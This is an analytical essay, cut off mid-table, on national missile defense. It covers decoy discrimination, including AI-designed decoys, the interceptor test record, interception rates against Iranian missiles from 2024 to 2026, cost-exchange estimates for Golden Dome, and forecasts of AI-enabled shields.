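The defender could generate those variations by computer. Wang, Song and colleagues produced their dataset from the physics of heat, motion and light, without observing any missiles. AI could invent thousands of possible decoys, simulate how each would look to every sensor, and train a classifier on all of them. The classifier might then learn to estimate physical properties, such as how fast an object cools, instead of memorizing particular designs. This is a good answer to much of the training-data argument, though a simulation can still leave out a material or trick that the rival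 has thought of. More training data also would not help with decoys that the sensors cannot tell apart from warheads, because it would only add examples of the same readings.

To deal with those decoys, a defender has to collect new information, for example by using more sensors at closer range. A balloon that resembles a warhead to one radar may not resemble one when radars at other frequencies and angles, infrared cameras and visible-light telescopes observe it at the same time. The 2012 National Academies review proposed observing the objects for a long time with high-frequency radars and infrared sensors together, but the Pentagon chose a lower-frequency radar with poorer resolution. In 2013 it also canceled a planned group of tracking satellites, which the review had criticized as expensive and too far from the missiles to help much in telling warheads from decoys. A much larger network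 of cheap satellites could get closer, and it would be more practical if AI reduced the cost of building them.

Satellites might also watch the missile release its payload. A missile recoils far more when it pushes away a 300 kg warhead than when it releases a 1 kg balloon at the same speed. But the release may take only seconds, and the attacker chooses where it happens. Wright notes that engineers have found ways to release warheads while the last stage is still burning, and its thrust could mask the recoil.

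The most promising idea is to disturb the objects and see how they react. If a laser pulse gave each object a push of one newton-second, a 1 kg balloon would change speed by 1 m per second and a 300 kg warhead by about 3 mm per second. Five minutes later, the balloon would be 300 m from its expected position and the warhead about 1 m. A warhead tied inside a balloon would also be detectable, because the pair would barely move.

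SDI researchers considered using lasers and particle beams for this purpose, but nobody has fielded such a weapon. It would need to deliver a measured push to hundreds or thousands of objects, from hundreds of kilometers away, within minutes. A later American program planned to track and sort objects with lasers carried by drones, but the Pentagon requested no money for it in its 2022 budget.

When an interceptor hits an object, the flash may show what the object was made of. The Pentagon has put simple infrared detectors on 22 commercial satellites to observe these flashes. The American Physical Society thinks the detectors might be able to tell a destroyed warhead from a balloon, but is less sure that they could tell one from a piece of the rocket. By then, the defense has already used an interceptor on the object.

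### Decoys designed with AI

An attacker could also use AI, simulating the defender's sensors and repeatedly adjusting a decoy's shape, coating and motion until a classifier can no longer recognize it as a decoy. Some image generators are trained in a similar way, with one neural network producing fakes while another learns to detect them. In theory, if the first network has enough capacity and training, the second does no better than chance.

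Unlike a computer image, a physical decoy has to fit inside the missile, survive the launch and inflate properly in a vacuum. But the attacker knows exactly what its own warhead looks like and can change the warhead as well as the decoys. The attacker also doesn't need AI as good as the defender's, since balloons and insulation are old technology.

Software can do more with electronic decoys. *Physics-Guided Variational Causal Intervention Network for Few-Shot Radar Jamming Recognition* describes jammers that record a radar's signal and send back an altered copy, which can create highly realistic false targets. A small transmitter of this kind might make a balloon look warhead-shaped to radar. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) cites research on defenses that use machine learning, including neural networks that recognize false echoes and radars that learn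 when to change frequency.

*A Multi-Layer Electronic and Cyber Interference Model for AI-Driven Cruise Missiles* (2025) proposes a system that would learn to choose among jamming, cyberattacks and false targets, with a reward for making an incoming missile miss. The system is only a concept, meant to protect ground targets from cruise missiles. But a decoy with a heater and a transmitter could use similar software to change its appearance in flight.

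The defender can keep its sensors and classifiers secret, so the attacker may design its decoys to fool the wrong model. The defender can also update its software in hours, while decoys may sit inside a missile for years. The attacker can protect itself by putting different decoys on different missiles, so that a defender that learns to recognize one set won't automatically recognize the others.

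However, AI cannot make a 1 kg balloon respond to a push as a 300 kg warhead would. If a defender learned to weigh objects in space, the attacker would have to carry heavier decoys, and therefore fewer of them. At some point, the attacker would do better to load more warheads instead, and every object the defense faced would then be a real nuclear weapon.

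## Flight tests and combat: how often interceptors hit

The leakage calculations above used a 55 percent chance that each interceptor hits its target. That is the success rate in tests of Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system deployed to protect the continental United States from ICBMs. By the American Physical Society's count, its interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999.

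### Twenty tests in 25 years

| Years | Tests | Targets destroyed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 8 | 5 | The kill vehicle did not separate from its booster (twice); a sensor's cooling system failed |
| 2004–2005 | 2 | 0 | The interceptor did not launch (twice) |
| 2006–2008 | 3 | 2 | The kill vehicle struck only a glancing blow |
| 2010–2013 | 3 | 0 | Thruster and radar faults; vibration in the guidance system; the kill vehicle did not separate |
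| 2014–2023 | 4 | 4 | |

Counts that treat the glancing blow, in 2006, as a success give 12 out of 20.

Many of the failures resulted from haste. President George W. Bush wanted the system in place by 2004, so the Missile Defense Agency installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test. The agency has since made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle, and canceled the latest in 2019 after its cost tripled.

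The more recent tests went better. In 2017 an interceptor hit an ICBM-range target for the first time. In 2019 the agency fired two interceptors about 50 seconds apart at another such target, Wasserbly reported in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. In December 2023 an interceptor using only two of its three booster stages hit an intermediate-range target launched from a cargo plane, Janes reported.

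No later intercept attempt is publicly known, so the record in late 2026 is still 11 hits in 20 attempts. DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* reports that the new discrimination radar in Alaska tracked a live ICBM-like target for the first time in June 2025, but the interception was only simulated. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the replacement interceptor, which will carry several kill vehicles, was still in ground tests in August 2026 after motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

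None of the failures in the table happened because an interceptor homed in on a decoy instead of the warhead, but the tests made that error unlikely. When the agency used decoys, it made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor with the difference in advance. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. The launch time was never a surprise, only two targets had the range of an ICBM, and no test involved more than one attacking missile. In Wilkening's formula, k is the chance of hitting a known object and D is the chance of finding the right one. The tests measured k but revealed very little about D.

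### What a sample of 20 can establish

Even for k, 20 tests leave a wide margin of error. If we treat them as independent trials with the same chance of success, the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives the range of success rates compatible with the results. With p = 0.55, n = 20 and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.646 ± 0.238) ÷ 1.192

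or 34 to 74 percent. Suppose 11 warheads arrive without decoys and the United States fires all 44 of its interceptors, four at each. At the low end of the range, it has a 10 percent chance of stopping all 11. At the high end, the chance is 95 percent.

The four straight successes since 2014 may be a better guide to the present system, but the interceptors now in silos carry three types of kill vehicle with different records. Even a system that succeeded only 47 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in four tests in a row.

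More testing could narrow the range, but only slowly. The agency would need about 300 tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a defense stops at least 99 percent of warheads. Those tests would take 375 years at the rate so far and cost at least $60 billion, at $200 million to $300 million each. Showing the 99.96 percent needed for even odds against Russia's whole missile force would take about 7,500 tests. By comparison, the Navy tests its Trident II missile about five times a year.

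More tests of the same kind would also not reduce the larger uncertainty, which comes from the difference between a scripted test and an attack by someone trying to defeat the system. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among similar tests.

The Pentagon's testing office has found that the system, with all its planned sensors, has demonstrated a capability against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures". In 2021 it judged that the simulations meant to fill the gaps between tests were not good enough to quantify the system's effectiveness. Both findings are consistent with the record, but neither concerns an attack by Russia or China.

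### The Aegis test

Congress also ordered a test of the Navy's Aegis system against an ICBM-range missile. In November 2020, a ship northeast of Hawaii fired an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor and destroyed the warhead. This mattered to Russia and China because the Navy can put these interceptors on dozens of ships, so a defense of 44 interceptors might grow to several hundred.

The test showed that this smaller interceptor can hit an ICBM-range target, but it was one hit under highly favorable conditions, and the ship still had to move to a better position. The director of the Missile Defense Agency said the interceptor had to steer harder than in any earlier test. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that parts of the interceptor might not suit the job. To cover much of the country, Aegis ships would also have to fire at warheads using data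 from distant radars, and nobody has shown that they can do this reliably against ICBMs.

### Iran's missiles, 2024 to 2026

In combat, unlike in scripted tests, the enemy chooses when to fire and how many missiles to use. Since April 2024, Iran has fired more than 2,000 ballistic missiles at Israel, the Gulf states and US bases. The figures below are for Israel, where the evidence is best.

| Attack | Ballistic missiles launched | Impacts | Share stopped, excluding failed missiles where possible |
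|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 110–130 | 7–10 | 80–87% |
| October 2024 | 181–200 | about 45 | about 75%; 80–86% near Tel Aviv |
| June 2025 | 550–574 | 49–64 | 78–86% |
| February–April 2026 | 550–650 | 90, including 64 cluster missiles | no comparable figure |

Much of the disagreement about interception rates is over which missiles to count. After Iran's April 2024 attack, Israel's military said it had stopped 99 percent of the drones and missiles. *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) points out that this figure probably included weapons that had failed on their own. About half of the ballistic missiles failed, which left 50 to 70 that threatened Israel, and 9 or 10 of those got through. *Can Iran Restore Its Missile Mojo?* (Eisenstadt and Nadimi, 2024) puts the number that got through at 7 to 9.

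Fetter and Wright studied the October 2024 attack on Israel by counting missiles in a video shot from Amman, Jordan, and comparing the count with reported impacts. They concentrated on Tel Aviv, where Israel would have tried to stop every missile. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* extended the method to the whole attack. Israel and the US Navy fired about 30 interceptors at missiles in midcourse and stopped at most 15. About half of the remaining missiles were headed for Nevatim air base, where defenses stopped only 65 percent of them. The number of missiles may have overwhelmed the defenses, or Israel may have saved interceptors because a large air base can absorb conventional hits.

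If Israel fired two interceptors at each missile, Fetter and Wright's overall interception rate of 80 to 85 percent implies that each interceptor had a 55 to 60 percent chance of hitting. That is close to the American test record, but partly by coincidence, because the weapons and targets were different.

The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* claimed an 86 percent success rate against Iranian missiles in the 12-day war of June 2025. *Shielded by Fire* (2025), from JINSA, a Washington institute that favors close US-Israeli defense ties, counted 273 interceptions and 49 impacts from 574 launches. That gives 85 percent, leaving out missiles that were not counted as either interceptions or impacts. An earlier JINSA count of 201 interceptions and 57 impacts gives 78 percent. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran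 War* reached 84 to 86 percent by assuming that a quarter of Iran's missiles malfunctioned. If half had malfunctioned, as in April 2024, the same number of impacts would imply a success rate of only 77 to 79 percent.

The war that began on February 28, 2026 was the largest test of missile defense so far. Israel's military counted about 550 missiles fired at Israel in 40 days and another 850 at Gulf states (Israel Hayom, *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion*, 2026). The New Arab gives a higher figure for Israel, 650. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) estimated in late March that defenders across the region had stopped over 90 percent of ballistic missiles. The United Arab Emirates claimed 99 percent by March 10 (Armstrong, 2026). CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that some Gulf states reported 80 to 90 percent, and it treated even those figures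 with caution.

The share of Iranian missiles that hit populated areas in Israel rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks of the war to about 27 percent from March 13 to 22. This was largely because Iran had switched to cluster warheads, which scatter 24 to 80 small bombs from high altitude. Defenders had to hit these missiles above the atmosphere, before the bombs came out, and only the Israeli Arrow-3 and the American SM-3 could do that. Israel sometimes let the small bombs fall to save interceptors.

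Some failures came in clusters too. On March 21, several attempts to stop two missiles with large warheads all failed, and the missiles injured nearly 200 people in Dimona and Arad. In Beit Shemesh, where one missile killed nine people, Israel had fired several interceptors, none of them Arrows, according to a Ynet report collected by Airwars. These cases suggest, but do not prove, that shots at the same missile tend to fail together.

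### Running out of interceptors

THAAD is the Army's interceptor for short- to intermediate-range missiles, and Patriot covers smaller areas at lower altitudes. In June 2025 the United States fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of its stock, according to a CNN report republished by JINSA. Arms Control Wonk could confirm only 39 launches from video, still more than the 12 interceptors produced in fiscal 2025.

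Estimates of interceptor use in 2026 disagree more sharply. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) first calculated that US forces had used 190 to 290 of about 360 THAAD interceptors and 1,060 to 1,430 of 2,330 Patriots in 39 days, according to *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026). By July, CSIS analysts had raised their estimate of the prewar THAAD stock to 452 and estimated that 234 to 278 remained, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported, which means that 38 to 48 percent had been used. CNN's later figure of nearly 80 percent, cited in Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026), matches the top of CSIS's first estimate. The higher prewar stock probably explains much of the gap between the estimates.

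On any of these estimates, defending against a regional power's conventional missiles used up a large share of the American interceptor stock in weeks. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* expects replacing the THAADs and Patriots to take three years or more. The shortage also affected decisions. When fighting resumed in July, a missile got through in Jordan and killed US troops. President Trump then put off a larger attack on Iran, partly because a heavy Iranian response might exhaust the interceptors, according to New York Times reporting cited in *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026). An Israeli general interviewed in that article cautioned that no outsider could know whether this concern was decisive.

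### Automation in these battles

Public accounts describe a good deal of automation but do not show what AI contributed. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each short-range rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. It is unclear whether Israel used similar software against the much faster Iranian missiles. Cicurel credits the 2026 results mainly to shared warning data, American officers in Gulf command centers and the extra batteries sent before the war.

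Coordination still broke down on March 1, when Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters during the heaviest Iranian fire. Published accounts don't give enough detail to tell whether better software would have identified the planes as friendly or a more automated system would have fired on them sooner.

### From Iranian missiles to ICBMs

A national shield would face some of the same problems. It would have to assign interceptors under pressure, and a concentrated salvo could exhaust one area's defenses while interceptors sat unused elsewhere. Its sensors would also be targets. In 2026 Iran struck a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar, of a type the American homeland system also uses, and a THAAD radar in Jordan. Cicurel thinks cheap, low-flying drones probably reached several radar sites because their radars were built to watch high altitudes.

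The war is also the closest combat evidence on combining a first strike with a defense. Iran launched over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day but fewer than 30 a day in the second week, as American and Israeli aircraft destroyed its launchers. This made the defenders' work far easier. But Iran was still firing after 40 days, during which the aircraft dropped about 36,000 munitions. A nuclear power would not have to spread its retaliation over weeks.

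Israel's interception rates against Iranian missiles cannot be applied to a US defense against ICBMs. Iran's missiles flew 1,250 to 1,700 km, and Israel's Arrow-2 can reportedly stop targets moving at up to about 3 km per second, while an ICBM's warhead travels at nearly 7 km per second. Two or three Arrow-2 sites can cover Israel's whole population, but the United States is 470 times larger in area. Fetter and Wright found that the missiles Iran fired in 2024 carried no countermeasures, so the defenders did not have to distinguish warheads from decoys.

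Missiles that get through a defense also do far more harm if they carry nuclear warheads. Armstrong calculates that in 2026 Iran's missiles killed about four people in Israel for every hundred that arrived. Most of the missiles had conventional warheads and poor accuracy, and people had time to reach shelters. If a defense stopped 85 percent of the 100 warheads on one Russian submarine, 15 nuclear explosions would follow. Kasapoglu, writing after the October 2024 attack, judged that the same interception rate would be catastrophic for Israel if Iran used weapons of mass destruction.

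Optimists such as Matthew Kroenig, who served on a congressional commission on nuclear strategy, argue that "the facts have changed" since people said missile defense could not work. Vice Admiral Jim Syring, then head of the Missile Defense Agency, told reporters that the 2017 ICBM test had replicated a real threat, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. Fetter and Wright reply that Israel's experience with missile defense has "little or no relevance" to the threats the United States faces.

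Interceptors can hit ballistic missiles and have done so repeatedly in combat, as the optimists say. Fetter and Wright are right that this does not make a nuclear shield feasible, but "no relevance" is too strong. The evidence on overwhelming defenses and using up their interceptors is relevant, and it is mostly unfavorable to the defense.

Israel's speed in improving its missile defenses may be the best argument for optimism. It added improved versions of Arrow in the months before the June 2025 war, the last one a week before the fighting began, and later adapted Iron Dome as a final line of defense against ballistic missiles. AI could speed up such work. But Iran adapted too, and its switch to cluster warheads helped raise its hit rate ninefold within weeks. In a nuclear war, the defender might have only half an hour to discover what the attacker had changed.

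## Cost models: adding interceptors against adding missiles

In the Iran war, the United States used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. A shield against Russia or China would face a similar problem even in peacetime, because a rival can respond to new interceptors by building more missiles. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to cancel one more dollar of the attacker's spending. If the ratio is above one, the defense fails the last of the Nitze criteria, which requires a defense to be cheaper to expand than to overcome.

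### The $1.2 trillion estimate

The most detailed outside estimate comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes costs for Congress. The Pentagon had not released a design for Golden Dome, so for *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) CBO designed its own system to meet the terms of Trump's executive order. Building this system and running it for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. New Space Economy lists the system's main parts.

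| Part of CBO's system | Size | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Space-based interceptors | 7,800 satellites | $743 billion |
| Regional defenses, mostly for the terminal phase | 35 sites | $187 billion |
| General research and testing | | $92 billion |
| Tracking satellites | 135 satellites | $90 billion |
| Ground-based midcourse interceptors | 3 sites, 60 interceptors each | $46 billion |
| Aegis interceptors based on land | 4 sites, 48 interceptors each | $29 billion |

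The space-based interceptors could engage ten ICBMs launched at almost the same time, with two shots at each. Leaving them out would cut the total to $448 billion, but the system would no longer do what Trump ordered. CBO acknowledged that Russia or China could overwhelm the full system with missiles they already have. According to Payload, the estimate omits some likely expenses, including research on directed-energy weapons and any space-based interceptors for the midcourse phase.

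### Two other models

In September 2025, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimated that six possible versions of Golden Dome would cost between about $250 billion and $3.6 trillion over 20 years. The most expensive was meant to be the most robust shield possible against every kind of air and missile attack, according to his description, quoted by the Association of Air Force Missileers. Erwin (2025) reported in *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock* that Harrison also published the software behind his estimates and invited critics to enter their own numbers. The speed of the interceptors and the type of fuel in the enemy's missiles strongly affected the results.

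In September 2026, Sam Lair, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein published a Foreign Policy Research Institute model of the orbiting layer alone. They used a formula that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller devised in 1990 to argue for Brilliant Pebbles. The formula multiplies the absentee ratio by the number of missiles launched together. The table shows their results for interceptors that travel at 4 km per second and fire 30 seconds after a missile launch.

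| Missiles to stop | Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One North Korean base, with hypothetical missiles that burn for 100 seconds | 4 | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| One Chinese silo field | 110 | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
| One field of Russia's new Sarmat missiles | 34 | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

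These fleets would have only one interceptor in range of each missile, and they would have to double in size to take two shots. The Russian fleet is small partly because the model allows a hit as late as 100 seconds after the Sarmat's engines stop. By then, the missile could have released most of its warheads, of which it probably carries about ten. (The report's text prices a doubled version of this fleet at about $4 billion, but its own table implies nearly $23 billion.)

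Lair, Lewis and Stein chose assumptions that favor the defense. In their model, an interceptor reaches full speed instantly and costs $1.3 million before launch costs, roughly what the government expected to pay for a Brilliant Pebble, adjusted for inflation. They call that price unlikely. A complete SM-3 Block IIA interceptor costs almost $30 million, and two past spacecraft that tested related technology cost around $100 million each in today's money.

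### Why cheaper launches may not help much

At CBO's average price of $22 million per satellite, including launch, the first 7,800 would cost about $172 billion. Most of the remaining cost of the orbiting layer comes from replacing them. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's explanation that the satellites have to fly so low that thin air drags them down within about five years. The government would need to replace nearly 1,600 a year and buy roughly 30,000 over two decades.

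Refueling the satellites in orbit might keep them up longer, but Lair, Lewis and Stein doubt it would be cost-effective. Refueling would take thousands of close maneuvers between spacecraft, every satellite would need a refueling port, and other components would still wear out.

Supporters of space-based interceptors often point to the fall in launch prices since the 1980s. In May 2025, CBO recalculated the cost of several older designs at current prices. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that cheaper launches alone cut the 20-year totals by 30 to 40 percent, from $264 billion to $161 billion for the cheapest design and from $831 billion to $542 billion for the most expensive. But those designs dated from 2004 and 2012. CBO warned that North Korea had since built more and better missiles, and that a defense that also covered Russia and China might need a much larger fleet.

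Further cuts in launch prices would do little to lower the cost of CBO's 2026 design. CBO assumed a launch price of $500 per kg, which it expects new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship to make possible. At that price, launch makes up less than 5 percent of the $743 billion cost, so even free launches would save at most about $37 billion.

In the model by Lair, Lewis and Stein, launch is the largest cost. They used the current commercial price of a Falcon 9 launch, about $4,200 per kg, so launching a 715 kg satellite costs around $3 million, more than twice the price of the interceptor. At CBO's launch price, putting their fleet against the Chinese silo field in orbit would cost about $45 billion instead of $118 billion. The two models differ on how much launch matters mostly because they assume different prices for the satellite. Cheaper launches save a large share of the cost only if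 the satellites are also cheap to make.

### The Pentagon's objections

General Guetlein rejected CBO's estimate. "They're not estimating what we're building," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. He argued that CBO had taken technology from the early 2000s, designed to defend limited areas, and multiplied it to cover the country. He also said CBO had ignored the savings available from commercial satellite makers, and he expected AI and advanced manufacturing to help lower prices.

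Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, questioned CBO's assumptions about the number and type of interceptors. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO's analysts did not know what Golden Dome would cost, and gave them credit for admitting it.

CBO accepts that it priced a different system. David Mosher, who heads its national security division, said its task was to estimate the cost of Trump's order. Guetlein complained that CBO had not consulted his office, but in August 2026 Mosher said the office had repeatedly turned down CBO's requests for a briefing, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). The office may since have briefed CBO; Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026), a blog post, reports that it did so four months after the estimate appeared.

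Guetlein and Karako are right that $1.2 trillion is not a forecast of what the Pentagon will spend on Golden Dome. Guetlein has said he may leave out space-based interceptors if they prove unaffordable, and that CBO's estimate of $22 million per satellite is above his target. But Harrison pointed out that Guetlein "is not building what is called for in the executive order," according to SpaceNews' *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*. Harrison sees almost no chance that the interceptors will get past the prototype stage.

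Better manufacturing could greatly reduce the price of each satellite, but not the share of satellites that are out of range when an attack begins. CBO may have underestimated that share. Lair, Lewis and Stein could reproduce its fleet size only by assuming that interceptors fire about 15 seconds after a launch, which leaves almost no time to decide whether to fire. The American Physical Society estimated that stopping ten Hwasong-18 missiles would take a fleet two to nearly five times as large as CBO's, even with only one shot at each missile.

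### One more ICBM against one more share of the fleet

Dividing $743 billion by ten missiles gives about $74 billion for each missile the fleet could engage at once. Russia and China do not publish the price of an ICBM, so the best available comparison is with an American one. In July 2024, the Pentagon estimated that 659 Sentinel missiles, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, would cost $140.9 billion. That is $214 million each in 2020 dollars, or about $270 million in today's dollars.

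This price is probably far more than a rival would pay for one extra missile, since it includes Sentinel's development and new launch facilities. Sentinel has also gone badly over budget, and CBO (2025) lists it first among the programs that drove up its projections of US nuclear spending. The price excludes 20 years of upkeep, which CBO's figure for the satellites includes. But even doubling the price would only halve the ratios below.

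| Orbiting fleet | Cost over 20 years | Missiles engaged at once | Cost per missile | Ratio to a $270 million ICBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's design | $743 billion | 10 | $74 billion | 275 to 1 |
| Expanding CBO's design fivefold | $2.3 trillion more | 40 more | $56 billion | 210 to 1 |
| Fleet against one Chinese silo field, one shot each | $449 billion | 110 | $4.1 billion | 15 to 1 |
| The same fleet, with launches at $500 per kg | $110 billion | 110 | $1.0 billion | 4 to 1 |

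The second row is closest to a true cost-exchange ratio because it measures the cost of expanding an existing fleet. It uses CBO's estimate that five times as many interceptors would cost about $3 trillion. The last two rows use the cheapest fleet Lair, Lewis and Stein found for a 30-second delay, with 6 km-per-second interceptors, and allow for four generations of satellites over 20 years.

For CBO's design to reach parity, its cost would have to fall by 99.6 percent, to $2.7 billion, or about $90,000 for each of the 30,000 satellites, including launch and operation. Launching one 715 kg satellite at $500 per kg would cost about $360,000, four times that amount. The satellites would have to be much lighter, or launch prices would have to fall to around $125 per kg, which would still leave no money to build them. If a rival's next missile cost $50 million instead of $270 million, the cost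 ratio would rise to nearly 1,500 to 1.

The last row shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. With very cheap interceptors and very cheap launches, the defender would be within a factor of four of parity if it fired one shot per missile, or about eight if it fired two. But the attacker can raise the ratio again by building missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. By the same formula, replacing the 190-second missiles in the Chinese field with 100-second ones would raise the number of interceptors the defender needs from 12,500 to about 61,000. China would have to pay for the new missiles, but the faster burn would add little to the cost if it was going to replace the old ones anyway.

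A rival could also shoot at the satellites. Lair, Lewis and Stein cite a 1990 Lawrence Livermore study that gave small ground-launched rockets a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit. They note that the anti-satellite weapons Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study.

A rich country does not strictly need interceptors to be as cheap as the missiles they stop. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so if defense cost 15 times as much as offense, the two countries would spend similar shares of their income. That would not work against China, whose economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's. A government might also pay far more than the price of a missile to save a city from it. This is a strong argument for defending against North Korea, which can afford relatively few missiles, but a defense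 meant to cancel a great power's second strike has to keep up with whatever that power builds next.

### When the average misleads

The $74 billion per missile applies only to missiles launched almost together from one region. If ten more were launched from far away or several minutes later, different satellites would be in range, so the same fleet could engage 20 missiles, at $37 billion each. *Space Based Interceptor Scaling*, an earlier analysis by Canavan, likewise found that fewer interceptors are out of range when an attacker launches from a larger area or from several areas.

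In the extreme case, every satellite would get a chance to fire. At two shots per missile, 7,800 interceptors could engage 3,900 missiles, and the cost would fall to $190 million per missile engaged, less than the price of a Sentinel. The two costs would be equal if the fleet engaged about 2,750 missiles. But Russia and China together have only about 800 ICBM launchers, and they would have to spread their launches almost perfectly around the world and over time for the defense to work this well.

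The cost to the defender of one more missile therefore depends on where and when the attacker can fire it. A missile launched when spare interceptors are overhead costs the defender nothing extra. If the attacker puts the missile in its largest silo field and launches the whole field at once, the defender needs another $56 billion of satellites to keep up. A country building missiles to preserve its second strike would choose the second option, although an American first strike might leave it unable to coordinate such a large salvo.

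### Interceptors on the ground

A ground-based interceptor can wait in its silo for 20 years and, in the midcourse phase, reach warheads from many different launch sites. Few are out of position when an attack comes, so the cost-exchange ratio is much lower than for space-based interceptors. Harrison drew the same lesson from CBO's report, saying "you can do a lot with ground-based defenses."

CBO estimated that a new site with 60 interceptors, a radar and a command center would cost about $15 billion to build and $410 million a year to run. Over 20 years that comes to $23 billion, or $387 million per interceptor. Adding interceptors to an existing site costs less. Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* reports a 2021 Pentagon estimate of $2.3 billion for 21 next-generation interceptors, excluding development. That is about $110 million each, or $135 million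 in today's dollars. The estimate predates delays in the program.

The table compares both prices with a $270 million missile carrying one warhead. The interceptor counts come from the earlier examples, in which each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting.

| What the defense faces | Interceptors per warhead | Cost at $135 million each | Cost at $387 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warhead alone, two shots | 2 | $0.27 billion (1 to 1) | $0.77 billion (3 to 1) |
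| A warhead alone, four shots | 4 | $0.54 billion (2 to 1) | $1.5 billion (6 to 1) |
| A warhead with 19 imperfect decoys | 11.4 | $1.5 billion (6 to 1) | $4.4 billion (16 to 1) |
| A warhead with 19 identical decoys | 80 | $10.8 billion (40 to 1) | $31 billion (115 to 1) |

Stopping a lone warhead costs roughly as much as the missile that carries it. Firing two interceptors at each warhead would still let one in five through, but shoot-look-shoot would stop 96 percent with an average of 1.7 interceptors each. At the lower interceptor price, that comes to about $235 million per warhead, slightly less than the missile. If North Korea had no effective decoys, the United States could probably afford to stay ahead of it this way.

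A great power can do better by putting several warheads on each missile. With three per missile, the missile costs the attacker $90 million per warhead, and the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's, with four interceptors per warhead at the lower price, rises from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1. With ten, it is 20 to 1. These figures leave out the cost of the warheads, but Russia already has many in storage and some room for them on its existing missiles. If it loaded 100, the United States would need 400 more interceptors to take four shots at each, which would cost $54 billion at the lower price or $155 billion with new sites.

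Taking four shots at each of the 1,596 warheads in Russia's deployed missile force would require nearly 6,400 interceptors at 106 sites and cost about $2.5 trillion over 20 years. Even if Russia used no decoys and each shot succeeded or failed independently of the others, about 65 warheads would get through on average.

Decoys raise the defender's costs more than extra warheads do, because they are so cheap. If the sensors cannot tell a balloon from a warhead, the defender has to spend four interceptors on it, which cost $540 million even at the lower price. The defender therefore spends more than the attacker unless each balloon costs more than that.

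## Forecasts: whether an AI lead could make a national shield practical

The cost models assume that people will keep designing and building weapons at roughly today's speed. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could change that. In 2026 he published two papers on how a country with an AI lead might disarm its rivals, including an unusually detailed forecast of the missile shield such a country could build.

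The idea slightly predates Pimpale's work, which added a design and a price list. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that robot factories "could churn out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile", a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

### What the leader would build

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. His longer paper, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a world between 2032 and 2038 in which AI does most programming and nearly all routine office work, though it isn't necessarily superintelligent. Either the United States or China is well ahead in AI. Russia appears only as a target, because it has no significant AI industry. Pimpale estimates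 that the leader could become able to disarm its rivals two to five years after getting far enough ahead.

In that plan, the leader would first try to destroy its rival's silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and the shield would have to stop only what survived. Pimpale puts the surviving force at a few dozen warheads in one passage and a few dozen missiles in another, which could carry several times as many warheads. He thinks a defense against an intact arsenal would probably remain implausible even with AI, so even in this optimistic forecast he doesn't claim that a shield alone could cancel a great power's second strike. The leader would also have to find the submarines, and on 80,000 Hours Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects them to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 more years.

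Pimpale's shield has three layers. Ground-based rockets would each carry many small kill vehicles. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would attack missiles during the boost phase. Lasers would push on objects in space to tell warheads from decoys. He prefers solid-state lasers because engineers can do most of the testing on the ground.

| | Price before AI | Pimpale's forecast |
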